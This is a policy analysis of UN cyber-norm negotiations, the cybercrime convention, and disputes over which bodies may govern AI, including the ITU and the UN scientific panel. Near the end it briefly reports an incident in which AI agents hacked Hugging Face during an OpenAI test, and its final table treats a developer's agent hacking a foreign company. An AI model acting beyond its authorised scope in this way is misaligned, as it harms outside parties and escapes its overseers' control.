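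### Two rival groups and the reports of 2021

After the failure, Russia turned to the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority. Its 2018 resolution created the first OEWG, open to every member state, and included a reworded list of norms that the United States and EU members opposed. The Assembly also approved a US resolution setting up another expert group. The vote counts imply that at least 64 of the UN's 193 members supported both resolutions. Those governments presumably cared more about having talks than about who sponsored them.

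Both groups reached consensus in 2021, which few would have predicted after 2017. The open group finished in March and reaffirmed that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. Every member state could now claim a part in the norms that 20 experts had written. To reach consensus, the group's Swiss chair, Jürg Lauber, moved the contested arguments into a separate summary under his own name. The consensus report therefore neither called for a treaty nor mentioned humanitarian law.

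The 25 experts went further in May. They wrote guidance on how to carry out each norm. They also noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. Russia, China and the United States all had experts in this group, but Cuba did not. One group had failed over the wording on humanitarian law in 2017, but four years later the major powers accepted it, at least with that reassurance attached.

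In December 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, less than three months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### What the second open group agreed, and what it dropped

The second OEWG ran from 2021 to July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Gafoor had the group adopt a progress report every year, each building on the one before, and Meyer thinks this made the final report easier to adopt. By the last session, states had already accepted much of the text.

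The group's most practical product was a directory of national points of contact, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert whom other states can reach about a cyber incident. If a power grid fails and its engineers trace the traffic to servers in a neighbouring country, they can send that country's contact a request on a standard template before anyone makes a public accusation. The UN periodically tests whether the contacts respond. However, states are not obliged to give useful answers, so one that ordered an attack can reply without revealing its role.

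Both camps like the directory. NAIIS, a Russian association for international information security, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Zimbabwe called it one of the group's most practical achievements and that the Russian delegation made improving it a priority for 2026. EU Cyber Direct says that one of the Mechanism's most likely near-term results is turning the directory into a working tool for crisis communication, which implies that it is not one yet.

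The final report of July 2025 contains no new norms and postpones the question of how international law applies to particular operations. The checklist that the EU wants to improve remained a draft. Negotiators achieved what IISD, a Canadian think tank that reports on UN negotiations, calls a "fine balance" of views largely by leaving things out.

The most important omission was explicit language on humanitarian law. In July 2026 Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico and Senegal, called its loss especially regrettable. The report also left out a 2024 resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. Brazil said the consensus reports reflected the debates less on international law than on any other subject in the mandate.

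States that wanted a treaty were disappointed too. Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* reports that a group of countries led by Nicaragua argued for legally binding agreements at the last session. Some delegations wanted language reserving ICT for "exclusively peaceful purposes". The United States, Canada and Australia objected that armed forces already use ICT in conflicts and that humanitarian law should govern that use. In the final text, states are to "promote" peaceful uses. The treaty's supporters did keep consideration of additional binding obligations in the Global Mechanism's mandate.

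Canada and Chile, backed by 42 states, proposed that any government wishing to exclude an outside organisation, such as a company or charity, should give its reasons in a public letter. Under their proposal, states would vote if they could not agree. The group instead adopted rules under which a state should object "judiciously" and may give the general basis for its objection "on a voluntary basis", in the wording of the UNODA page on the Mechanism.

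### The disputes of 2026

The Global Mechanism began with a dispute over its chair. A rival candidate to Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, had emerged in the weeks before the March session, so nobody had the standing to consult governments in advance, according to Binding Hook. López took office without a vote, but with only twelve hours of meetings, the session settled little else.

#### The agenda

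López proposed an agenda based on the five parts of the UN framework: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity building. Iran and Russia wanted it to reproduce a paragraph from an earlier consensus report, which would have added gaps in the law and possible new binding obligations to the item on international law. The EU and Canada replied that the draft already cited all the agreed documents, and that singling out one paragraph amounted to renegotiating them. Digital Watch reports that the United States preferred to let the July session adopt its own agenda. The March session ended without agreement on an agenda.

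In July delegations adopted an agenda for both 2026 and 2027 without objection. When López opened the debate on law, she described the topic as including the "possible future elaboration of additional legally binding obligations", if appropriate. This wording named the subject Russia and Iran wanted discussed, while "if appropriate" avoided committing any state to new obligations. Four months of consultation seems a long time for that result, but it does show that the two camps can still compromise on a text.

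#### The co-facilitators

After the March dispute over who should appoint the four co-facilitators of the thematic groups, López consulted governments for three months and then named the co-facilitators herself on 29 June.

Nicaragua protested at the July session on behalf of itself, Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The eight states dissociated themselves from the procedure and refused to treat it as a precedent. Russia added that it "does not recognize this decision", according to the UN transcript.

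Iran had the best legal argument on that side. An early draft of the Mechanism's rules had authorised the chair to appoint the facilitators, but negotiators removed the clause because it lacked consensus. Iran took the removal to mean that states had deliberately withheld the power. López's supporters replied that chairs of other General Assembly bodies routinely make such appointments. Removing a clause can also mean that negotiators failed to agree either way, and then the usual practice is a sensible fallback. But Iran is right that the rules do not clearly give the chair this power.

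López had paired a developed country with a developing one in each group. Venezuela also objected that this even split over-represents developed countries, which are a small minority of the UN's members. Russia had said the same in March.

The appointments stood despite opposition from a minority of eight, because López treated them as her own decision and never put them to the membership. The veto in the Global Mechanism is therefore somewhat narrower than Russia claims. But the eight can still block the thematic groups' recommendations, which need consensus in the plenary. Russia has said it will regard reports without unanimous approval as illegitimate, and Iran opposes even a factual summary by the co-facilitators, arguing that no summary can be fully objective.

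#### Companies, universities and charities

López consulted Russia and the seven other states that had excluded outside organisations, but none changed its mind. Britain said that six of the organisations Russia blocked had taken part in the previous talks. The excluded organisations included the EU's security research institute and a centre for cyber law at Poland's University of Łódź. States also blocked experts from the University of Exeter. Exeter scholars had written a handbook on international law in cyberspace with Estonia, Japan and a NATO-affiliated centre, and it was posted on the Mechanism's web page that week.

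The EU excluded one applicant, the Russian security company Positive Technologies, and published its reasons: the company is under EU sanctions and holds a licence from Russia's security service, the FSB, which it has supported as a client. Russia complained that its organisations had been shut out. Both sides are willing to use the veto, but Russia made 43 objections and justified them with a general charge of bias. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), signed by Microsoft and more than 30 other organisations and experts, argues that objections on this scale turn the procedure into "a general bar to non-governmental participation".

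Italy got around the problem by including contributions from its four excluded organisations in its own speeches, which a government with good contacts can do. Kiribati said the excluded groups were very often the partners that states like it depend on most.

Delegations did not settle whether the exclusions also apply to the thematic groups. Canada, Britain, Chile, Colombia and others hold that these meetings are informal and need no accreditation, and they point to a meeting in May 2024 where unaccredited experts spoke. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba want the same rules to apply to all meetings. China argued that if the groups follow looser rules, states will not trust their results enough to put them in a final document, and the groups will become "nothing more than a workshop". China itself might react this way. Whatever the groups do at their first meeting in December 2026 will probably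 become the practice.

#### Why procedure decides substance

In a temporary group, a bad procedural compromise expires with the mandate. The Global Mechanism has no end date, and states can change its rules only by consensus, so the first interpretation of those rules to become established is hard to reverse. EU Cyber Direct points out that the review conference at the end of the five-year cycle can reconsider how the Mechanism works, but will start from whatever practice has developed by then.

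The people who choose a session's organizers, question and speakers do much to shape its outcome before anyone debates the law. Suppose two diplomats are preparing a session on a cyberattack that has shut down a power grid. If they ask delegations which existing norms and laws the attack broke, and invite an engineer who investigated a real case, the session would produce a list of steps for carrying out the norms. If they ask which gaps in the law the attack exposed, and hear only from governments, it would produce a list of reasons for a treaty.

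Another drawback of making the Global Mechanism permanent is that delegations can always put off agreement until the next year. The earlier groups had to agree on something before their mandates ended, and according to EU Cyber Direct, that pressure produced the OEWG's results.

### The treaty debate in July 2026

When delegations turned to the law, they were less evenly divided than their procedural quarrels suggest. China called Russia's proposed convention a "very good basis for discussion", which was stronger support than in 2023, when it did not co-sponsor the outline. Cuba argued that voluntary norms depend entirely on states' political will, and that the yearly rise in cyberattacks proves such norms insufficient. Venezuela said that existing law does not automatically apply to cyberspace and needs adapting.

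South Korea answered that existing law is sufficient. Ireland acknowledged gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but saw no evident gaps in the law itself. New Zealand gave an example of a gap in understanding. States agree that coercive cyber operations can breach the rule against intervening in another country's affairs, but they have not settled when an operation becomes coercive. Altering the vote count would surely be coercive, but stealing voters' data might not be, and much between the two is uncertain.

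Israel opposes a treaty, but supporters of one could use part of its reasoning. It warned against assuming that rules written for the physical world carry over to data, and noted that the sea, aviation and outer space each received their own legal framework after long deliberation.

Many smaller and developing states took a position between the camps. The Pacific Islands Forum and Singapore want states to understand the existing law before they look for gaps. Malawi said that the most significant gap is "between legal consensus and practical implementation", but that it would join treaty talks if evidence showed a real need. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying today's law and eventually adding special rules. France concluded from the debate that only a few states consider a treaty a priority. That seems right, although in a body that works by consensus, a few states are enough to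 keep the subject under discussion or to block progress on it.

### The cybercrime convention

Iran's delegate cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime as proof that states need new law, arguing that nobody would have had to negotiate it if existing law had been enough. The argument deserves attention because the convention is the only binding text on ICT that the UN has produced.

The convention deals with crime and contains very little about how states should treat each other. Parties must outlaw acts such as breaking into computer systems, intercepting or damaging data, online fraud, distributing child sexual abuse material, and sharing intimate images without consent. They must give their police the power to preserve and seize electronic data. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in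 prison. Nothing in the convention bans a government from using its military hackers to attack another country's power grid.

Russia proposed the negotiations in 2019, and the General Assembly approved them by 79 votes to 60. The United States and EU members voted against, partly because a 2001 European cybercrime treaty was already open to other countries. They took part anyway and softened the text considerably. Negotiators left out the "extremism" offences Russia had wanted, but the Assembly asked them to keep working on a protocol that could add more crimes.

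Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the resulting treaty. They worried most about the rule on serious crimes, because each government decides which crimes carry four years in prison. A state that imposes such a sentence for insulting its president could ask another state for a critic's emails. The other state may refuse if it believes the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, but it does not have to. Opponents also worried about security researchers. Because parties may outlaw unauthorised access without requiring dishonest intent, a researcher who breaks into a system to report its flaws could be prosecuted.

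Supporters replied that the text contains more human rights language than earlier UN crime treaties, including a clause against using the treaty to suppress rights. In August 2024 Iran called a vote to delete that clause and lost by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. The committee could decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus failed. In the Global Mechanism, which requires consensus, Iran could have blocked the clause alone.

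The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. It had 72 signatories at the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China, Britain and the EU, but not the United States. The convention will take effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

The convention shows that rival powers can still agree on an ICT treaty, even during a war in Europe. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on the treaty Russia wants. Every government wants to catch criminals, but a treaty on state conduct would restrain the negotiators' own intelligence services and armed forces. The talks also strained the countries with the fewest resources. Kiribati said that three years of talks had taken nearly all its delegation's capacity, and that at the end "our networks at home were not one day better defended".

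### Whether states observe the norms

The known cases are discouraging. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off power to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had planted code in Russia's power grid. President Trump denied the report. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese hackers of maintaining access to US energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied the accusation. On 13 July 2026, a week before the Global Mechanism met, the EU blamed the FSB for sabotaging critical infrastructure.

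Meyer concludes that states have often violated the norms they agreed to, and cites the apparently widespread placing of malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. According to the United Nations transcript, the International Committee of the Red Cross told the July session that cyber operations in recent wars had disabled power, water and banking, and had also hit medical facilities. Its own systems had also been attacked.

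These cases show that the norms do not reliably restrain powerful states, but not that the norms have no effect. Nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected, and many actual attacks are secret. Most of the accusations also come from rivals of the accused. There has been some cooperation of the kind the norms recommend. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States, but this cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

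States seem to follow the protective norms better than the ones that require restraint. The EU has described the laws and agencies it uses to carry out each norm. Ghana has designated 13 sectors as critical and audits their operators, and South Africa passed a law on critical infrastructure in 2019. Governments would have wanted to protect their own power grids anyway, so this is only modest evidence that the norms changed anything. But the norms gave countries with new cyber agencies a list to work from, and several African and Pacific delegations said they were using it.

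A binding treaty would not necessarily restrain states better than voluntary norms do. The UN Charter's ban on force is binding, and Russia invaded Ukraine anyway. France told the July session that the strongest advocates of a new treaty were "trampling existing international law underfoot". Russia's conduct is a good reason to doubt its motives, but it also slightly weakens the European position, because it suggests that clarifying existing law would not restrain Russia either. Under a norm or a treaty, a government considering an attack will ask whether others could prove it was responsible and how they would respond.

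### Slow success or repeated deadlock

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July session that ICT security stood out among the subjects in her charge because states had regularly reached consensus on it, even in bad times. The record gives her claim considerable support. In 2005 governments disagreed about what the talks should cover. They have since accepted that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace and agreed on eleven norms, a directory and a permanent forum. More than 100 states have now published views on how international law applies to cyberspace, alone or through bodies such as the African Union. Most of this happened while the leading powers were accusing each other of attacks.

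The talks have succeeded mostly on where states meet, whom they contact and which general principles they affirm. They have made very little progress since 2017 on the hardest subject, which is what states' armed forces and spies may do to each other. Cuba's objection to humanitarian law in July 2026 was nearly the same as the one that helped cause the expert group to fail in 2017. The 2021 expert group found wording that the major powers could accept, but the wider UN membership declined to repeat it in 2025. Neither camp has a proposal that the other is close to accepting.

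At a treaty conference, the same governments would still disagree about self-defence and humanitarian law, and they would add a new dispute about information content. Putting implementation first is probably the better choice for now, mainly because it helps weak states defend themselves whether or not strong states show restraint. However, it does little to answer Cuba's complaint that attacks keep increasing.

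### What would settle the matter

Better evidence of how states behave would help most in deciding whether a new treaty is needed. ICT4Peace has proposed that states take turns reviewing each other's compliance with the voluntary norms, as they already do for human rights in the UN's Human Rights Council. Reviewers could ask every government which infrastructure it has told its forces not to attack, how it handles requests about hackers on its territory, and when it last answered one. The answers would be self-serving, but outsiders could compare them with known incidents over a five-year cycle. If states kept attacking power grids after agreeing to be reviewed, the case for relying on voluntary norms would be very weak.

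The legal question should be tested on specific cases, such as malware that a state has hidden in a rival's power grid but never used. Norm (f) concerns damage, and the malware has so far done none. International law does not clearly forbid spying in peacetime, and the intruding state can say that it was only spying. A treaty would add little if most governments' lawyers found the intrusion unlawful anyway. But if they found it lawful and their ministers wanted to ban it, supporters of a treaty could point to a real gap. The thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure could work through this case at its first meeting.

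Governments could also test each other's sincerity with a much shorter treaty than Russia's. It would forbid peacetime cyberattacks on hospitals, power and water, let independent investigators establish the facts, and leave out the content of information, export controls and market dominance. The idea already has some support: in July Pakistan asked for clear commitments to keep health care, energy and water off limits in both peace and war. A refusal by Russia and China would suggest that they want a treaty chiefly for the clauses this one omits, while the United States and Europe could not refuse it without admitting that they object to being bound as well as to the dangers of Russia's draft.

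## Which international body may deal with AI

The United States submitted a proposal to the November 2026 meeting of ITU member states in Doha that would bar the agency from supporting work on AI governance, regulation or ethics. The resolution it wanted to amend placed no duties on AI developers. The United States apparently wanted to stop the agency from moving towards rules that might impose such duties.

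Governments have had similar disputes over the Global Mechanism and the UN's scientific panel on AI. They argue first about which body may take up a subject, and sometimes they never get to the subject itself.

### What the choice of body decides

The choice of forum affects who can vote and who can help draft the text. Each state has one vote at the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years to elect the agency's leaders and set its priorities. Companies, universities and charities attend only as observers. According to the Internet Society, itself an observer, observers generally don't chair meetings and have few chances to speak in the main sessions, although they can join smaller meetings and talk to delegations. In SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, a company's engineer can help draft the text as part of a national delegation. The developer of a flaw-finding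 model could therefore help write a test for it in SC 42, but would have no vote if governments took up the subject at the ITU conference.

The choice of body also affects which officials attend. Delegates to the ITU usually come from telecommunications ministries and regulators, while foreign ministries send security diplomats to the Global Mechanism. A telecommunications official may know little about the law of armed conflict, and a disarmament diplomat may never have read a test report on an AI model.

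A body's mandate limits what its delegates can discuss. If a delegate raises military AI in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, others will object that the Dialogue covers only civilian uses. This kind of objection is convenient for governments because they can make it without saying what they think of the proposal.

Forum shopping means choosing a body for the result it is likely to produce. Russia did this in 2018 when it took the cyber talks to the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority. A government can also try to keep a subject out of a body where it expects to lose. If no existing forum suits it, it can found one, as China did with its World AI Cooperation Organization.

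Some arguments about mandates reflect practical concerns rather than forum shopping. A delegation of three people cannot cover five sets of talks, and two bodies working separately may write conflicting rules. A rough test of a government's motive is whether it will discuss the subject elsewhere. A government that calls AI safety unsuitable for the ITU but proposes a serious discussion of it in another body is probably worried about competence or duplication, while one that objects in every body is objecting to the subject itself.

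### The ITU and Resolution 214

In Bucharest in 2022, the ITU's members adopted the agency's first resolution on AI, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (Resolution 214). They told the agency, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its studies, information-sharing and training on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient, and to help create the networks that AI needs. They also asked the secretary-general to work with other UN agencies through AI for Good, a platform the ITU runs with more than 40 of them, and to report on the work every year.

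Under this text, an ITU group could study how a phone company uses AI to manage network traffic, but the text gives the agency no role in deciding whether a model is safe to release. It does not contain the words "governance", "regulation", "ethics", "safety" or "risk". Members came closest to expressing concern when they wrote that AI brings "both opportunities and challenges" and that countries must bridge digital divides to benefit fully from it. They also acknowledged that UNESCO, the OECD and the joint ISO/IEC committee were already working on AI.

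The resolution combined a draft from the US and Canada with one from CEPT, a regional association of European telecommunications authorities. In their draft, which the ITU has posted, the US and Canada wrote that AI could help achieve the UN's development goals in fields from health to energy and trade. CEPT's draft, *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), also tied AI to those goals.

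In *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022), the London-based digital rights group Global Partners Digital predicted that the resolution would lead to little more than some guidance documents and toolkits, and would not change the ITU's mandate. But the group warned that governments might later use the resolution to extend the agency's work on AI, as they had with the internet of things.

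That forecast has held up fairly well. Two years later the United States itself joined Australia and Canada in asking for more ITU work on AI standards, in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024). At their standards assembly in New Delhi, ITU members adopted a resolution on the subject, which cites Resolution 214 first (ITU, 2024). In 2025 Egypt won agreement on a further resolution directing the ITU's development arm to give technical help and training, especially to developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

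According to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, by 2026 the secretary-general was dividing the agency's AI activities into three "pillars", one of them called "Standards and Policy", and had requested extra money for them. Policy is a wider subject than efficient networks, so the US complaint that the ITU was outgrowing its mandate had some basis, although the United States had encouraged part of that growth.

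#### The six proposals in Doha

Member states submitted 287 documents to the Doha conference, which contained six proposals on Resolution 214. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, described the six for CircleID and singled out the American one.

The United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", in line with President Trump's September order. It also proposed removing references to concerns that members shared and prohibiting ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.

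The prohibition would have mattered most. It would have let the ITU write a specification for how AI systems exchange data over a mobile network, but not help Kenya's regulator draft an AI law. Many cases would have fallen between these two. A standard for labelling AI-generated video, for instance, is a technical specification, but governments want it mainly because they intend to regulate fakes. Any member that disliked such a standard could have cited the prohibition to argue that the ITU had no right to work on it.

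The other five proposals came from Australia, the African Telecommunications Union, the Arab states, CEPT (for Europe), and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Rutkowski calls all five modest. Their sponsors apparently wanted to adjust the 2022 resolution, whereas the United States wanted to reverse its direction.

Their earlier actions give some idea of what each wanted but are only indirect evidence about the 2026 wording. Egypt, both an African and an Arab state, had just led the resolution on training. European governments had linked AI to sustainable development in their 2022 draft. Australia had joined the United States in 2024 in asking for more work on standards. China wants the ITU to play a larger part in AI standards, and its decision to file jointly with India, a rival with which it disputes a border, suggests that support for this work does not follow the usual alliances. The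 decisions by Australia and the Europeans to submit their own texts also seem significant, because the United States had worked with both on ITU resolutions about AI.

The United States deliberately sought change through resolutions rather than treaty amendments. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), submitted in March, opposed any change to the ITU's constitution and convention, the two treaties that govern the agency, and said that members could set its direction through "more dynamic mechanisms". A resolution is easier to amend than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. But in a body that seeks consensus, the existing text usually survives unless members agree to replace it. In Doha the United States wanted a large change, so the practice of consensus that helps it block proposals elsewhere worked against it.

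#### The outcome

The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The agreed priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and more technical expertise in developing countries.

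The final wording of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the last day but restricted them to authorised users. The announced priorities show that the ITU will continue working on AI, but not which side won, because the ITU could still write standards for security and interoperability even if it were forbidden to work on governance. The 21 missing signatures don't reveal much either, since delegations may leave early or lack authority to sign.

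At the same conference, member states still re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as ITU secretary-general, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Global Partners Digital attributed part of her first victory, over a Russian candidate in 2022, to her record of development work, which appealed to poorer countries. Before the conference, *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, advised the United States to build coalitions, since "a vote of one does not win at the ITU." It also warned that delegates who reflexively reject certain phrases will be left out of the conversation.

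The narrower case for limiting the ITU is good. The Internet Society supports ITU studies of AI that stay within the agency's technical remit and do not repeat work under way elsewhere. Telecommunications engineers have no special knowledge of when an algorithm is unfair or a model too dangerous to release. This would explain the US proposal more convincingly if Washington had named another international body for those questions, but it has mostly opposed the alternatives too.

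### The older fight over the internet

Governments argued about the ITU's scope long before AI became an issue. The agency originally worked on international telecommunications, such as telephone calls between countries. The Internet Society dates the ITU's expansion into information technology and internet studies to the 1998 plenipotentiary conference, and ITU members have debated the agency's proper role since.

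The ITU's role in the internet was awkward because other organisations already ran it. ICANN coordinates domain names, and engineers write the main protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join. Governments advise ICANN but do not control it. States that wanted more authority over the internet, including Russia and China, had reason to prefer the ITU, where only governments vote.

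The dispute reached a critical point in December 2012 at the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai. Governments met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that dealt largely with how national phone companies connect their networks and pay each other. Russia and several allies wanted the treaty to recognise states' rights to manage internet names and addresses within their territory. They withdrew that proposal, but the final package still contained an article on unwanted bulk messages and a non-binding resolution on the internet. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use the article to justify inspecting and filtering content.

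The ITU's leaders had promised to make decisions by consensus. On the last full night, Iran called for a vote on a passage about states' access to international telecommunications, and members approved it 77 to 33. The United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others also refused. Only 89 states signed in Dubai, fewer than half of the ITU's members.

Supporters of the new text had enough votes to adopt it but could not make the dissenters join. The revised treaty took effect among the states that accepted it, while the 1988 version remained in use for others. The United States had refused to sign, so the treaty could do little to change how the large American internet companies operated. An AI treaty adopted in the same way would have the same weakness, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

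ITU members have been reviewing the regulations ever since, under a separate text, Resolution 146. Some governments that rejected the 2012 treaty hoped to end the review at the 2022 conference, but members reconvened the expert group. On 7 November 2026, two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the review works, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other members wanted to reopen treaty negotiations or end the review. The ITU has not publicly explained how it settled the matter.

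AI has already come up in this review. Hill (2025), in *Call for AI red lines*, asked the expert group to support binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. This was one participant's paper, not a government's proposal, but it shows a possible route from a treaty about telephone networks to binding rules on AI. It also makes it easier to understand why the United States wants an explicit prohibition. If the United States expects any reference to AI to be expanded later, as happened with the internet, it has reason to object while the texts are still harmless.

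This suspicion may also keep the ITU from doing useful work. Global Partners Digital reports that in 2022 members rejected proposals for the agency to develop vulnerability databases. A shared database could help a small country find out which of its systems contain the flaws that AI models are now discovering by the thousand. It could also duplicate existing databases, or give attackers a list of targets if the ITU protected it badly. Members will find it harder to judge these practical questions on their merits when every new task looks like a step towards government control of the internet.

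### AI in the Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism has a much better claim to discuss AI in cyberattacks. States created it to address the use of ICT in international security, and its mandate covers existing and potential threats. Delegates can therefore discuss an attack in which AI found the vulnerability without first having to amend a resolution.

Delegates raised AI at the first full session in July 2026. They discussed threats on the first and second days before turning to the norms, according to UNIDIR. They called AI a force multiplier, meaning it lets a small team do the work of a larger one.

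Delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN discussions on AI governance. A modest version of this request, which seems sensible, would leave general AI regulation to the Global Dialogue and let the Mechanism examine how attackers use AI and how states should respond. A stricter version would send any question about AI models elsewhere, including how an attacker obtained one and whether its developer could have prevented the misuse, so the Mechanism could not consider one of the main causes of an attack while discussing it.

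The Mechanism's practice of deciding by consensus favours the stricter version. If 190 delegations want a recommendation about dangerous models and one says that the subject belongs to another forum, the recommendation fails. The United States could raise this objection to protect its developers, and Russia or China could raise it to protect an intelligence service that uses similar tools.

It also makes sense to confine the debate on AI to attacks on computer systems, since a general debate could reopen the quarrel over whether information security covers content.

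One of the Mechanism's two thematic groups deals with emerging ICT threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure. Its title plainly covers an AI system that finds flaws in a power grid's software. The first practical test will be the group's first meeting, due in the week of 7–11 December 2026, which it shares with the group on capacity building. The threats group can ask what defenders should do when the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it shrinks from weeks to hours, or how a state should warn others about a flaw that its own AI has found.

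The group cannot order a developer to test a model or delay its release, and any recommendation it drafts needs consensus in the plenary. But it could be useful without wider powers. Governments could agree, for example, to use the directory of national contact points to pass on urgent warnings about flaws found by AI. This would suit a forum on ICT security and would not duplicate anything in the Global Dialogue.

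### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The two newest UN bodies on AI began as part of a more ambitious plan. An advisory body appointed by Secretary-General Guterres wanted a global AI fund with $10 billion to start and a "small, agile" AI office in the UN secretariat, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. Guterres had spoken favourably in 2023 of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the advisers thought it premature to pursue the idea. As the article's title indicates, the Biden administration was already cool towards a central role for the UN.

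In August 2025, governments created something much smaller. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution, without a vote. The panel's 40 members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write a yearly report that may inform policy but may not prescribe it. Governments and others can discuss such findings at the Dialogue's meetings, which alternate between Geneva and New York.

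The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This made agreement easier because the leading military powers did not have to worry about scientists examining their weapons, and because other forums were already dealing with military uses. A group of government experts in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons for years, and the Assembly's First Committee took up military AI more generally in 2024.

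Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate for AI in cyberspace than for missiles. A model that finds a flaw in a power grid's software does the same thing whether an electricity company or an army is using it. The panel may study how often the model succeeds, but if the panel also assesses what an army could do with the model, some government will say that the panel has exceeded its mandate.

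#### The vote on the panel

The 2025 agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. It approved Guterres's list of 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence.

The vote count is strong evidence that few governments were willing to oppose the panel openly. It is weaker evidence of enthusiasm, since more than 70 of the 193 members did not vote. Russia and China also supported the panel, although both are wary of outside experts in the Global Mechanism. They can more easily accept an expert panel that governments appoint, and that cannot look at armed forces, than a university that applies to attend.

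The United States had called for a similar vote in the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development and lost 33 to 1, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance*. The commission had adopted its main resolution by consensus for two decades, and the Atlantic Council regrets the loss of a cooperative habit that the United States itself had promoted. But the votes also meant that a single objector could not stop the work, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the UN to work on AI.

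At a leaders' summit on AI in New Delhi later that month, Guterres said the panel would work towards "science-led governance", while the American delegation warned against centralised control, as AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reported. The panel summarises research and has no control over AI, so the US objection makes more sense as a prediction. Governments could later cite the panel's findings to justify rules, much as climate negotiators cite the UN's climate panel.

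#### What the Geneva meeting produced

Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, timed to coincide with the ITU's AI for Good summit. The ITU also coordinates a yearly forum on the internet and development, which ran from 6 to 9 July, according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). Holding the events in the same week let small delegations attend several for the price of one journey. It also put the ITU at the centre of talks on AI governance four months before the United States tried to exclude the agency from that work.

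The meeting's co-chairs wrote a summary of it. Governments did not negotiate the text, so they could not block it and do not have to follow it. The Dialogue avoided the deadlocks of the Global Mechanism because it had no power to make decisions. Its value depends on what governments do with the ideas they heard, and it is too early to judge that.

So far the panel has done more on severe risk than the Dialogue has. Its September brief examined the incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test and, as Borenstein reported, warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel completed the brief within weeks of the incident becoming a public issue, in time for the General Assembly's annual debate. The case was clearly within the panel's mandate because a private company was running the test.

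The panel will lose its most prominent supporter when Guterres steps down at the end of 2026. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. The next secretary-general will propose new members when the present three-year terms expire. But the candidate has to be recommended by the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, so a forceful advocate of international control over AI would have difficulty getting the job.

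### Whether an AI-enabled attack has a home

If every forum avoids duplicating the others' work, an attack involving both a dangerous model and a hostile government might fall outside all of their remits. Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that several forums give a proposal several chances, while a single forum would make it easier for any opponent to block. Whether those extra chances outweigh the risk of a gap depends largely on who carried out the attack.

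| Event | Where governments can raise it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A government's hackers use AI to cut off another country's power in peacetime | Global Mechanism; Security Council | One state can block a recommendation in the Mechanism, and five have a veto in the Council |
| An army does the same in a war | Security Council; First Committee; Global Mechanism | The panel and the Dialogue exclude military uses |
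| Criminals use AI to attack a hospital | Global Mechanism; cybercrime convention, once in force | The convention helps police pursue the criminals but puts no safety duties on the model's developer |
| A developer's AI agent hacks a foreign company during a test | Scientific panel; Global Dialogue | Neither can require anything of the developer |
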